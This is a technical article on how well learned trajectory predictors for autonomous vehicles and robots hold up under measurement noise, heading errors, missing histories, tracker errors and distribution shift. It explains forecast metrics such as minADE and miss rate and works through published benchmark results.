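# Robustness of learned trajectory predictors to input noise and distribution shift

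## What trajectory predictors do and how their errors are measured

A trajectory predictor is a trained model that takes the recent states of one or more moving objects and returns their future states. Self-driving cars use them to anticipate what other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will do over the next few seconds. Mobile robots use them to move among people, and researchers have built them for aircraft and simulated physical systems. Robustness is how accurate the forecasts remain when the input differs from the training data. In practice it nearly always differs, because developers train mostly on simulated tracks or on recordings that software later cleaned up, while a deployed predictor works from live measurements, often in places the recordings never covered.

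### The task

Let $X$ stand for the history, meaning the observed past states, $Y$ for the true future and $f$ for the predictor:

$$X=(X^{-H+1},\dots,X^{0}),\qquad Y=(Y^{1},\dots,Y^{T}),\qquad \hat Y=f(X).$$

Step 0 is the present, $H$ is the number of observed steps, and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps to forecast. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem in nearly the same notation. A state contains at least a position, and often a velocity and a heading.

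A standard example is the dataset from the self-driving company Waymo that Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) released in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It has more than 100,000 recorded street scenes, cut into windows of 91 steps at 10 steps a second. Each window contains 10 past steps, the present step and 80 future steps, so $H=11$ and $T=80$. The predictor receives one second of motion and must forecast the next eight. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 10 metres in the history and 80 metres in the forecast. Waymo held no formal competition on this data in 2026, but its *Challenges* page lists the leaderboards as still open. The most common pedestrian benchmarks are less lopsided, with 3.2 seconds of history and 4.8 seconds to forecast.

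Most predictors for road users take as input the history of the object being predicted, a map of lanes and crossings, the state of the traffic lights, and the histories of other road users nearby. They use this context because one second of an object's positions gives little information about a turn that begins four seconds later. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much the context helps an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. With only the vehicle's own history, the average error of its best forecast over eight seconds was 2.63 metres. Adding the road map cut that to 1.54 metres, and then adding traffic lights and interactions between road users cut it to 1.34. The context can be wrong or unfamiliar, and this too can cause errors in the forecast.

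Some predictors output the whole predicted future $\hat Y$ at once. Others use a rollout, in which they predict one step, append it to the history and predict the next step from the extended history. *MotionLM* (2023), for example, treats forecasting as language modelling, where a model generates a sequence piece by piece.

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller et al., 2019) compared two simple networks on five pedestrian scenes, training on four and testing on the fifth each time. The network that output all 12 future positions together had an average error of 0.74 metres. The LSTM, which predicted one position at a time, had an average error of 0.99 metres, and Schöller and colleagues suspected that its errors accumulated. The evidence for this is thin because the whole gap comes from one scene, outside a hotel, where most people walk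 at right angles to the usual direction in the other four. Without that scene, the LSTM's average error is slightly lower, at 0.51 metres against 0.53.

### The constant-velocity baseline

The simplest forecast continues the current velocity unchanged. For positions,

$$\hat Y^{k}=X^{0}+k\,(X^{0}-X^{-1}),\qquad k=1,\dots,T.$$

This baseline needs no training or map and uses only the last two positions. Because it does no filtering, it is sensitive to measurement noise. It is still competitive for pedestrians. In the five-scene test of Schöller and colleagues, it had an average error of 0.39 metres and a final error of 0.83 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.91 for the best neural network that also gave a single forecast. Robot builders still use it. For example, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies the same formula to pedestrians walking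 in straight lines.

On Waymo's data, the constant-velocity baseline has an average error of 11.0 metres for vehicles, compared with 1.34 metres for the full LSTM. Two choices in the test widen that gap. The baseline made one forecast, while the LSTM made six and only the best counted. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately favoured test objects that did not move at constant velocity, because most recorded driving is straight and steady and any model would score well on it. The result therefore does not show that a learned model's error is one-eighth of the baseline's in ordinary traffic.

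### Why predictors return several forecasts

The same history can lead to different futures. *FlowATC* (2026), a predictor for aircraft, describes a plane that may turn left, turn right, fly on or enter a holding pattern, when its past positions don't indicate which. Similarly, if half the cars approaching a junction with a certain history turn left and half turn right, the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error lies between the two, on a path that no car takes.

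Most predictors for road users return $K$ forecasts, each with a probability or a confidence score. Waymo's benchmark uses $K=6$. A predictor can forecast each road user separately or several jointly. Joint forecasts are meant to prevent conflicts such as two cars taking the same gap, but they are harder to get right because each forecast must fit every road user in the group.

### How to score a forecast

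For a single forecast, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and the true path over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For $K$ forecasts the usual scores take the best one:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat Y^{t}_{k}-Y^{t}\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat Y^{T}_{k}-Y^{T}\rVert.$$

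Here $\hat Y_k$ is the $k$-th forecast, and a benchmark reports the average over all road users in the test. Definitions vary a little. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) picks the forecast with the best endpoint and averages its error over the path, which can give a slightly higher minADE than the formula above.

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the $K$ forecasts ends close enough to the true position. Benchmarks set different limits for this distance. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses a fixed limit of 2.0 metres at the final step. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page sets separate limits across and along the direction of travel, and its *Interaction Prediction* page gives them as 3 and 6 metres at eight seconds. Those limits apply to road users faster than 11 m/s and are halved for those slower than 1.4 m/s. A forecast that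 ends 5 metres behind a fast car's true position is a miss under the fixed limit but a hit under Waymo's, so miss rates from different benchmarks are not comparable.

The collision rate is the share of cases in which a predicted path runs into another road user. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, uses only the highest-confidence forecast and counts cases in which the predicted vehicle's outline touches that of any other object visible at the start.

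An example shows how these scores behave. A car approaches a crossing at 10 m/s and drives straight on. The predictor returns two forecasts. In forecast A, which has probability 0.9, the car brakes and stops after 30 metres. In forecast B, which has probability 0.1, it keeps going and drifts slightly to one side. For brevity, the example scores only four points in time. Positions and errors are in metres.

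| Time | True position | Forecast A (0.9) | Error of A | Forecast B (0.1) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (15, 0) | 5 | (20, 0) | 0 |
| 4 s | (40, 0) | (25, 0) | 15 | (40, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 6 s | (60, 0) | (30, 0) | 30 | (60, 1) | 1 |
| 8 s | (80, 0) | (30, 0) | 50 | (80, 1.5) | 1.5 |

Forecast A has an ADE of 25 metres and an FDE of 50 metres, while forecast B has 0.75 and 1.5. The minADE is therefore 0.75 metres, the minFDE is 1.5 metres and there is no miss. These scores are excellent even though the predictor gave a 90% chance to the car stopping, and a self-driving car that acted on this prediction would pull out in front of it. Weighted by probability, the average error is 22.6 metres. The overlap rate might reveal the problem, but only if another vehicle actually crosses the 30-metre point after seven seconds, because forecast A has the first car stopped there.

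### What "best of several" hides

Swapping the two probabilities would make the predictor far more useful but would not change minADE, minFDE or the miss rate. This matters for robustness tests because noise in the history may leave the six forecast paths almost unchanged while shifting probability from the right path to a wrong one. A test that reports only best-of-several scores will not show that damage.

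These scores also improve when a model makes more guesses. Schöller and colleagues added random errors to the pedestrian's heading in their own baseline, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, then drew 20 forecasts and scored only the best. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres and the final error from 0.83 to 0.56, enough to beat a neural network built to generate varied futures, even though the random errors contained no information about where anyone was going. The minADE of Ettinger and colleagues' LSTM also kept falling as they allowed more forecasts, and the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns of "deceptively low error values" when $K$ is large.

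Best-of-several scoring remains in use mainly because it makes comparison easy. *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Bird's-Eye-View Datasets* (2024) defends it as a way to compare models that give probabilities with generative models that produce only samples. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) cites several critics of the method but keeps it for comparability with standard datasets.

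Two alternative metrics take the probabilities into account. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) defines Brier-minFDE as minFDE plus $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the best forecast. In the example this gives 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31, and 1.51 after the swap. The score correctly improves when the better forecast gets the higher probability, but the penalty can never exceed 1, however far away the favoured forecast ends. The penalty would still be 0.81 if forecast A had been two metres off.

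Waymo ranks its leaderboard by a form of average precision, a score from object detection. Waymo sorts the forecasts by confidence, counts those outside the miss limits as false positives, and calculates the share of correct forecasts at or above each confidence level. In the single-car example, the score is 0.5 when the wrong forecast is ranked first and 1 after the swap. Ettinger and colleagues found that the score stopped improving after three forecasts at 3 and 5 seconds, and after six at 8 seconds, so extra guesses do not inflate it in the same way. Its weakness is that it depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure whether events the model gives a 90% probability happen nine times in ten.

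### Three ways the input departs from the training data

Clean data means tracks with less error than a deployed system's live measurements, either simulated or recorded and then corrected offline by software. Waymo's recordings are clean because the labelling software could use frames from before and after each moment. Wang and colleagues observe that most benchmarks assume clean histories.

Input noise is any difference $\delta$ between the state the predictor receives, $\tilde X=X+\delta$, and the true state $X$. This error may be random, like jitter in a detected position, or systematic, like a constant offset or a delay. A measurement error does not change how the real car moves, so the true future $Y$ stays the same.

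Distribution shift is a difference between a predictor's training data and the data it receives later, and perfect sensors would not prevent it. Wang and colleagues divide it into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a predictor trained on grid-plan streets is used at roundabouts. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, for instance because more cars turn left. In concept shift, the same input leads to a different future, as drivers in another city may not yield where drivers in the training city did.

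A step-by-step predictor takes its earlier outputs, including their errors, as input. In the Waymo case, with a window of 11 states, the input consists entirely of predicted states from the twelfth step onwards, 1.2 seconds into an eight-second forecast. If training always supplied the true previous states, the model has not been trained on inputs containing its own errors.

Input noise and distribution shift overlap, since adding noise to the inputs of a predictor trained on clean data is, strictly, also a covariate shift. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A filter can remove some measurement noise, but it can't help a predictor handle roundabouts if the training data had none.

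### Robust in what sense

Hagenus and colleagues describe a robust predictor as one that gives consistent outputs when the history changes slightly. That leaves open which changes count and what to compare. Let $L$ be an error score such as FDE. Average-case robustness concerns the expected error over the noise that a system is likely to meet, and worst-case robustness concerns the largest error that any change within a limit $\varepsilon$ can cause:

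$$\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[L(f(X+\delta),Y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(f(X+\delta),Y).$$

The average and the worst case can differ greatly, because random errors in 11 positions partly cancel, whereas an adversarial perturbation puts the whole allowance where the predictor is most sensitive. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee a good worst case, and a severe worst case may almost never occur on the road. Hagenus and colleagues also use the term natural robustness, meaning robustness to changes that obey the physics of driving and look like normal behaviour. This restricts $\delta$ and can apply to either the average or the worst case.

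Both formulas measure error against the true future. Some tests measure only how far the forecast moves, $\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert$, which is stability. A predictor that returns the same path whatever the history has perfect stability and is useless. The two quantities are linked by

$$\lVert f(X+\delta)-Y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(X)-Y\rVert+\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert,$$

so a forecast that is accurate on clean input and also stable must be accurate on noisy input, but stability alone promises nothing. Some instability is even desirable, since a forecast ought to change when a car really starts to brake, and in the first tenths of a second braking can look much like noise.

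Percentage increases in error can mislead in the same way. Suppose noise raises one predictor's error from 1.0 to 1.5 metres and another's from 3.0 to 3.1 metres. The first predictor's error grows by 50% and the second's by about 3%, but on noisy input the first predictor's error is still only about half as large.

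## How a small input error grows within a single forecast

A forecast extends the motion found in the history, so an error of a few centimetres in a measured position can grow to many metres at the horizon. For simple predictors, a short calculation gives the growth exactly.

### From position error to velocity error

Suppose that each measured position carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ metres along each axis, and that positions arrive every 0.1 seconds, as in Waymo's data. The constant-velocity baseline takes its velocity from the last two positions. The difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or 0.14 metres. Dividing by 0.1 seconds turns this into 1.4 m/s, about a pedestrian's walking speed. The forecast for step $k$ is $(k+1)X^{0}-kX^{-1}$, so at eight seconds, where $k=80$, its standard deviation along each axis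 is

$$\sigma\sqrt{(k+1)^2+k^2}=0.1\sqrt{81^2+80^2}\approx 11.4\text{ m}.$$

A straight line fitted by least squares to all 11 positions does much better. Number the steps from −10 to 0, so that their mean is −5 and their squared distances from that mean add up to 110. The line passes through the average position, whose error has variance $\sigma^2/11$, and its slope has an error with variance $\sigma^2/110$ per step squared. These two errors are independent, and step 80 lies 85 steps from the middle of the window, which gives

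$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{85^2}{110}}\approx 0.81\text{ m}.$$

Smoothing therefore cuts the error by a factor of 14, nearly all of it through a better estimate of velocity.

Both forecasts are weighted sums of the measured positions. The baseline's weights are 81 and −80, while the fitted line's weights lie between −3.8 and 4.0. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so adding the same offset to every position moves the forecast by exactly that offset. Learned predictors can behave similarly. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) reports tests involving the predictor Trajectron++ and the driving software Apollo. Shifting every past position moved the forecast by nearly the same amount, but shifting only some of the frames moved its endpoint by up to 2.5 times the shift. Errors that change from frame to frame distort the forecast more than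 a constant offset does, because they add false motion to the predictor's input.

### What smoothing loses

Fitting a line assumes that velocity was constant throughout the window. If a car began to brake at 3 m/s² just 0.3 seconds ago, it has lost 0.9 m/s, but the slope of the line has fallen by only 0.09 m/s because most of the 11 positions date from before the braking. The eight-second forecast therefore lands about 6.6 metres beyond where the car would be if it kept its current velocity. The velocity computed from the last two positions alone falls by 0.75 m/s, but noise of 1.4 m/s in that estimate hides the change. Braking has put the car only 13.5 centimetres behind where it would otherwise have been, barely more than the error in one position, so no method can reliably detect the braking from these positions alone.

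After one second of braking, the fitted line gives the velocity from half a second earlier, at the middle of the window. It overestimates the speed by 1.5 m/s and puts the endpoint about 12 metres too far ahead, an error as large as the noise it was meant to remove. A turn with the same sideways acceleration produces the same error across the road. Fitting a constant-acceleration curve removes the lag, but with only 11 noisy positions it raises the standard deviation at eight seconds to about 25 metres.

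Lane changes are also sensitive to input noise because they begin with small sideways movements. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) tested a model that classifies highway drivers as keeping their lane, moving left or moving right. Its accuracy was 90.1% without noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the motion and geometry inputs, measured in metres and metres per second, cut this to 82.6% at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 68.0% at 0.5. Accuracy fell faster for both kinds of lane change than for lane keeping.

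A neural network learns from its training data how to weight past positions. When the data are clean, the latest positions are the best evidence of current velocity, and training does not discourage the network from relying on them. Training on noisy data encourages the network to average over more of the history, but this also makes it react later to real braking.

### A wrong heading rotates the scene

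Before forecasting, most predictors for road users place the target's last measured position at the origin and rotate the scene so that the target's measured heading points along a fixed axis. A left turn then enters the network in the same form whether the road runs north or east. *ProphNet* (2023) converts the target's history, the other road users and the map to these coordinates. After forecasting, the predictor rotates its forecast back to the scene's original orientation.

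Let $\theta$ be the true heading and $\theta+e$ the measured one. Suppose the target will travel straight ahead for a distance $d$, and the network forecasts just that, the point $(d,0)$ in its own coordinates. Rotating this point back by the measured heading puts it at distance $d$ from the car but in a direction that is wrong by $e$. The car, the true endpoint and the forecast endpoint form a triangle with two sides of length $d$ and the angle $e$ between them, so the error is

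$$2d\sin(e/2).$$

At 80 metres, a heading error of 1 degree shifts the predicted position by 1.4 metres, an error of 5 degrees by 7.0 metres and an error of 90 degrees by 113 metres. With the noise assumed above, a system that computes heading from the last two positions would have a typical error of 8 degrees for a car at 10 m/s, and its heading for a pedestrian would be nearly meaningless.

The formula assumes that the network does not correct for the heading error, even though the error also tilts the history and the lanes. If the network rotated its forecast to match them, the final rotation would cancel the error completely. Training on clean data does little to teach this correction, because the target always points along the axis in that data.

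### Designs that depend less on the heading

Some predictors use one coordinate system for the whole scene. *Scene Transformer* (2021) centres Waymo scenes on the self-driving car, so an error in another vehicle's heading no longer rotates the map. The target's heading may still be an input, but the network can balance it against other inputs. According to *Narrowing the Coordinate-frame Gap in Behavior Prediction Models* (2022), such models must learn that a manoeuvre is the same in any position and direction, and they usually score worse than models centred on the target. Training them to imitate target-centred models improved their scores by 13.2% on the Argoverse benchmark and 7.8% on Waymo's.

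Other designs give each road user and lane its own local coordinates and encode their positions and orientations relative to one another. QCNet, a widely used predictor from 2023, works this way, which lets it reuse earlier computations instead of re-encoding the scene at each step. These designs still depend on heading. *SHARP* (2026), which also encodes scene elements locally, represents each element's pose by its position and the sine and cosine of its heading, so a wrong heading gives the network wrong relative angles. A designer could also keep the usual rotation but take the angle from a smoothed path, though that angle would lag in turns for the reason given above.

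### The 2023 benchmark

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, measured how much such failures matter. They chose three problems that they had met when running predictors in a real vehicle, and reproduced extreme versions of them in Waymo's data:

- **Missing road:** they removed all road information.
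- **Late detection:** they kept only the latest observation, as if the vehicle had just noticed the road user.
- **Noisy heading:** they added 90 degrees to the target's last observed heading.

The comparison covered four models. The constant-velocity baseline used the current position and the velocity recorded in the dataset. An LSTM used the target's own history but no information about the road or neighbours. MotionCNN takes the scene as a stack of images, with 3 channels for the road, 11 for the target's positions over time and 11 for those of all other road users. MultiPath++ takes lists of numbers that include each road user's speed and heading and how both changed since the previous step. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ return several forecasts, which gives them an advantage in minADE.

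The answers for Waymo's official test set are not public, so Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested on a third of its validation data, which contained 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists. The table shows minADE in metres over eight seconds for models trained only on the original data.

| Model | Original data | Missing road | Late detection | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
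| Constant velocity | 8.83 | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| LSTM | 5.16 | unaffected | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

The heading error multiplied the minADE of MultiPath++ by more than 15 and made every learned model worse than the constant-velocity baseline. The baseline was unaffected only because it does not use heading and the benchmark did not perturb the velocities it depends on, which came from Waymo's cleaned recordings. If it had computed velocity from the last two positions, noise of 0.1 metres in those positions would have made its forecasts very inaccurate.

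Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then retrained the learned models separately for each problem that affected them, using the original data plus an altered copy. Each cell in the next table gives the minADE on the original data, then on the altered data.

| Retrained model | Missing road | Late detection | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | not applicable | 5.17 / 9.37 | 5.39 / 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.35 / 1.59 | 1.34 / 1.75 | 1.45 / 1.46 |
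| MultiPath++ | 1.56 / 1.81 | 1.28 / 2.40 | 1.33 / 1.31 |

Retraining helped in every case, though by very different amounts. It usually raised error on the original data only slightly, and sometimes lowered it, but MultiPath++ retrained with missing roads had 16% more error on the original data. The published percentages hide this increase because they compare each retrained model's error on altered data with its own error on the original data. By that measure, losing the road adds only 16% to the retrained MultiPath++'s error, but the resulting 1.81 metres is 35% above the 1.34 metres that the original model achieved with the road.

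Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues concluded that training on a known problem works but does not guarantee robustness to unforeseen problems. The heading result supports an even weaker conclusion.

### A fixed error is easy to undo

Rotating a scene by exactly 90 degrees destroys no information. The retraining data contained only correct scenes and scenes turned by a right angle, and the network had plenty of evidence to tell them apart, because in a turned scene a moving car's history and most of the nearby lanes run at right angles to the car's supposed heading. The network only had to learn to recognise the turned scenes and turn its forecast back. That would explain why MultiPath++ did as well on the altered data as on the original, with an error of 1.31 metres on the altered data and 1.33 metres on the original.

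Real heading errors vary, so a network can't memorise a single correction for them. It must estimate the angle from the history and the lanes, which is much harder at 5 degrees than at 90 because a 5-degree tilt also looks like the start of a turn or a lane change. The benchmark therefore shows that an unexpected rotation can be disastrous but gives almost no evidence about how well retraining handles variable heading noise. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues left tests of different severities to future work.

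### Newer models under random noise

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, tested five recent predictors under more realistic conditions. They used Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities in which each scene has five seconds of history and six seconds to forecast. For objects that the car's sensors could detect, they added random errors in position, speed and heading that grew with distance. At 50 metres the standard deviations were 5 centimetres, 0.05 m/s and 2.9 degrees. They assumed that other vehicles sent the positions of hidden or distant objects by radio, in vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages. Errors in the sender's own location added noise to these positions, with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres in most tests and up to 5 metres in the hardest.

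The table gives the results for DeMo++, the least sensitive of the five models. The subscript 1 marks the score of the highest-confidence forecast, and the subscript 6 marks the score of the best of six forecasts.

| Noise added to DeMo++'s input | minADE₁ (m) | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) | Miss rate₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 12% |
| Sensing only | 1.77 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 16% |
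| Sensing and V2X, 0.5 m | 2.64 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 23% |
| Sensing and V2X, 1.0 m | 3.54 | 1.82 | 2.52 | 28% |
| Sensing and V2X, 2.0 m | 4.79 | 2.46 | 3.40 | 33% |

Salehi and colleagues describe the models as largely robust to sensing noise. That noise raised DeMo++'s minADE₆ by only 0.25 metres, but this is a 41% increase. At the 2-metre noise level, the error rose by 3.3 metres for the highest-confidence forecast and by 1.9 metres for the best of six, so the best-of-six score understates the effect of noise. An earlier paper by the same group, *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), assumed longer sensor ranges and obtained almost the same figures for this model.

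With 2-metre noise, a forecast from the last two positions alone would have an error with a standard deviation of about 170 metres after six seconds. DeMo++ has a far smaller error even without retraining, so it clearly has better sources of velocity, probably because speed and heading are separate inputs and the V2X noise affected only position. Average error rose by a larger factor than final error, which Salehi and colleagues take as a sign that noise distorts the shape of the path more than its end. A simpler possibility is that the predictor starts its forecast from a misplaced last position. This would shift the whole path by the same distance, which is a larger fraction of the average error than of the larger final error.

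Retraining on random noise also worked well here. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five, with V2X noise levels drawn at random between 0.1 and 2 metres. Forecast errors then stayed within about 1.2 times their noise-free values over that range and within about 1.5 times at 5 metres. The noise was different every time, so the models could not have succeeded by learning one fixed correction. Averaging over the input positions can explain much of the gain. When a line is fitted to 50 positions with 2-metre noise, its prediction six seconds ahead has a standard deviation of only 1.7 metres. That benefit depends on the position errors being independent, but satellite positioning errors often drift slowly and would not average out over five seconds.

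They also tried cleaning the input history for the original models with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a forecast from a motion model. With 5-metre noise, DeMo++ had a final error of 3.0 metres with the filter and 1.5 with retraining, while Forecast-MAE had 9.8 and 1.8. This comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage, because the filter's settings assumed position errors of 0.3 metres throughout and so gave bad measurements far too much weight. A filter set to the actual noise level would have smoothed more.

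The effects are much smaller in some tests. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise at levels of 0.2 and 0.4 to the input trajectories of two predictors trained on the driving dataset nuScenes, and minADE changed by only 0.75% to 2.1% on average. The datasets, models and noise all differ from those of Salehi and colleagues, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them. None of these newer tests varies the heading alone, so they don't answer the question left open by the 90-degree test.

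### Missing history or unfamiliar input

A predictor loses information when a target is detected late, but this cannot explain all of the error that remains in MultiPath++ after retraining. With a single observation, retraining reduced the error of MultiPath++ only from 2.49 to 2.40 metres, while it reduced that of MotionCNN from 3.96 to 1.75 metres. MotionCNN did better with less information, since its images do not show the target's current speed, which MultiPath++ receives as a number. At least 0.65 metres of the 2.40 must therefore come from the model or its training. One possible cause is that MultiPath++ takes frame-to-frame changes as inputs, and these do not exist when there is only one frame.

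A newer test supports the MotionCNN result. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the past tracks from QCNet's input on Argoverse 2, leaving only the current state and the map. QCNet's minADE over six predictions rose from 0.65 to 2.00 metres, and its miss rate rose from 16% to 52%. When they fine-tuned part of the network on examples with randomly hidden histories, minADE fell to 0.77 metres and the miss rate to 21%. About nine-tenths of the added error therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the input. Their own model, HiMAP, which recovers a history by searching earlier detections that no tracker has linked, reached 0.68 metres.

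How long a car has been tracked also matters, since a newly detected car soon acquires a history. Without fine-tuning, QCNet needed 13 or 14 tracked steps, about 1.4 seconds, before it became more accurate than HiMAP. The vehicles in the data travelled 10.7 metres on average in that time.

### When less input gives a better forecast

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found in the 2023 benchmark that many individual forecasts improved when they removed the road or the history from the input. They suggest that the models had not learned the true relationships in the data. The improvements alone are weak evidence for this, because even random changes would move some forecasts closer to the truth. If a forecast endpoint is 3 metres off and moves 1 metre in a random direction, it ends up closer to the true endpoint 45% of the time.

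Jost and colleagues provide better evidence by studying how each surrounding road user affects a forecast. They used Shapley values, which measure how much the score changes on average when one neighbour joins different subsets of the others. QEANet, one of the nuScenes predictors, had a minADE over ten forecasts of 1.12 metres with no neighbours, 1.05 with all of them and 0.96 with only those that had helped. The harmful neighbours cancelled more than half of the possible benefit. Part of the gain from removing them comes from hindsight, because Jost and colleagues used the true future to decide which neighbours had helped. On Waymo's data the harm depended on the model. MTR scored 0.700 metres with all neighbours, 0.695 with the helpful ones and 0.893 with none, so harmful neighbours hardly mattered. They mattered more for BeTop, which forecasts two road users jointly and scored 0.988 metres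 with all neighbours, 0.912 with the helpful ones and 1.221 with none.

When QEANet was trained five times from different random starting points, each model was consistent about which neighbours helped, but the five disagreed with one another nearly as much as random guesses would. Hindsight does not explain this disagreement. If a neighbour's effect reflected real behaviour, such as a car giving way, separately trained models should mostly agree. The models evidently learned different accidental patterns from the same data. In a related test on Waymo scenes, Jost and colleagues removed only neighbours that human labellers had judged irrelevant to the target's behaviour. This still changed the minADE by an average of 13% for MTR and 17% for EDA, another recent predictor.

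## Errors from real detectors and trackers

A deployed system has to build each object's position history itself, frame by frame, from camera images or lidar scans. The calculations so far mostly assumed that the error in each position is independent. Real detectors and trackers make errors that last for many frames, are biased in one direction, or attach part of one object's path to another's.

### From the sensor to the history

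A detector takes one image or scan and returns a box and a confidence score for each object it finds. Even when an object stands still, its box shifts slightly from frame to frame, an error called position jitter. The detector also misses objects that are far away or hidden. A miss at the start makes the object's history begin late, and a later miss leaves a gap in it.

A camera system must then turn the box into a position on the ground. One common method assumes the object touches the ground at the middle of the box's bottom edge and extends the camera's line of sight through that point to the ground. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres high and a bench hides the lowest half metre of a pedestrian 10 metres away. If the box stops at the top of the bench, the line of sight meets the ground 15 metres from the camera. The 5-metre error always points away from the camera and lasts until the pedestrian's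 feet reappear, when the measured position jumps back. If the camera is on a moving robot, errors in the robot's estimated position also make the measured positions of everyone it sees drift together.

Finally, the tracker predicts where each known object should be, compares this with the new detections and links the best matches. Many trackers predict with a Kalman filter, whose smoothing adds a lag. When two people cross, the tracker may link one person's new detection to the other's path, an error called an identity switch. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) lists heavy occlusion, crowding, fast movement between frames and sensor movement as causes.

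Smoothing reduces the effect of jitter but can increase the error from an identity switch. Suppose two cars are travelling side by side at the same speed, in lanes 3.5 metres apart, and the first six of the 11 positions in the history belong to the neighbour and the last five to the target. A forecast from the last two positions is correct, but a line fitted to all 11 has a false sideways speed of 4.8 m/s and ends 39 metres to one side of the target after eight seconds.

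### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A filter carries part of each error into its next estimate, so neighbouring errors resemble each other. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, imitate this with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that a constant pull draws back towards zero. With the average error set to zero, the error $n_t$ along each axis follows

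$$n_{t+1}=(1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number and $\sigma$ sets the size of the new error. They drew $\sigma$ for each pedestrian from the errors of a real tracker and set $\theta$ to 0.15. If $\Delta t$ is one frame, each error keeps 85% of the one before.

Suppose neighbouring errors in the earlier calculation have a correlation of 0.85, and the standard deviation of each position stays at 0.1 metres. The eight-second error of the two-point forecast falls from 11.4 to 4.4 metres because similar errors cancel in the difference, while the error of the fitted line rises from 0.81 to 1.16 metres because they don't average out. Smoothing therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 4 instead of 14. Correlation also reduces the track's frame-to-frame jitter from 14 to 5 centimetres, so software that estimates the noise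 level from jitter will underestimate it.

A constant bias changes the forecast as well as shifting it by the same distance, because it moves the object relative to the map and its neighbours. An offset of 1.8 metres is enough to move a car from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane into the next one.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues compared independent and correlated noise by training pedestrian predictors on corrupted tracks and testing them on real tracker output from a street camera in Oxford. For the predictor VISTA, minADE over 20 forecasts was 1.56 metres without added noise, 0.92 with independent Gaussian noise and 0.64 with correlated noise. For MART, another predictor, it was 0.79, 0.60 and 0.58. Correlated noise therefore had a large advantage over independent noise for VISTA but only a small one for MART. The method does not simulate gaps or completed identity switches.

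### What offline labelling removes

Waymo's software labelled the Open Motion Dataset after the drives, so it did not have to run in real time. Ettinger and colleagues describe a detector that proposed boxes in each lidar scan and a tracker that linked them through the recording. Another network then corrected all of an object's boxes together, using its laser points from every frame of the track. Software on a car has to use smaller models and has no access to later frames.

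To check the result, Ettinger and colleagues had three people independently relabel five stretches of driving. The offline boxes were about as close to the original labels as the new human labels were, while an on-board detector with a Kalman-filter tracker had a clearly larger average error. The comparison isn't exact, because each method found a different share of the objects.

Offline correction removes most jitter and many broken or merged tracks from Waymo's data. A predictor trained on that data therefore encounters few of these errors, and testing on it can't measure how they affect predictions. The data still has some gaps where range or occlusion prevented a measurement, and a flag marks those time steps.

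Using later frames may also leak information about the future into the history. If the software simply averaged each position with the five frames on either side, a car that starts braking at 3 m/s² at the present step would already appear 0.34 m/s slower in the history than it really was. Waymo's network is more complex than an average, and how much it leaks is unknown. Any leak would make test scores better than a live system could achieve.

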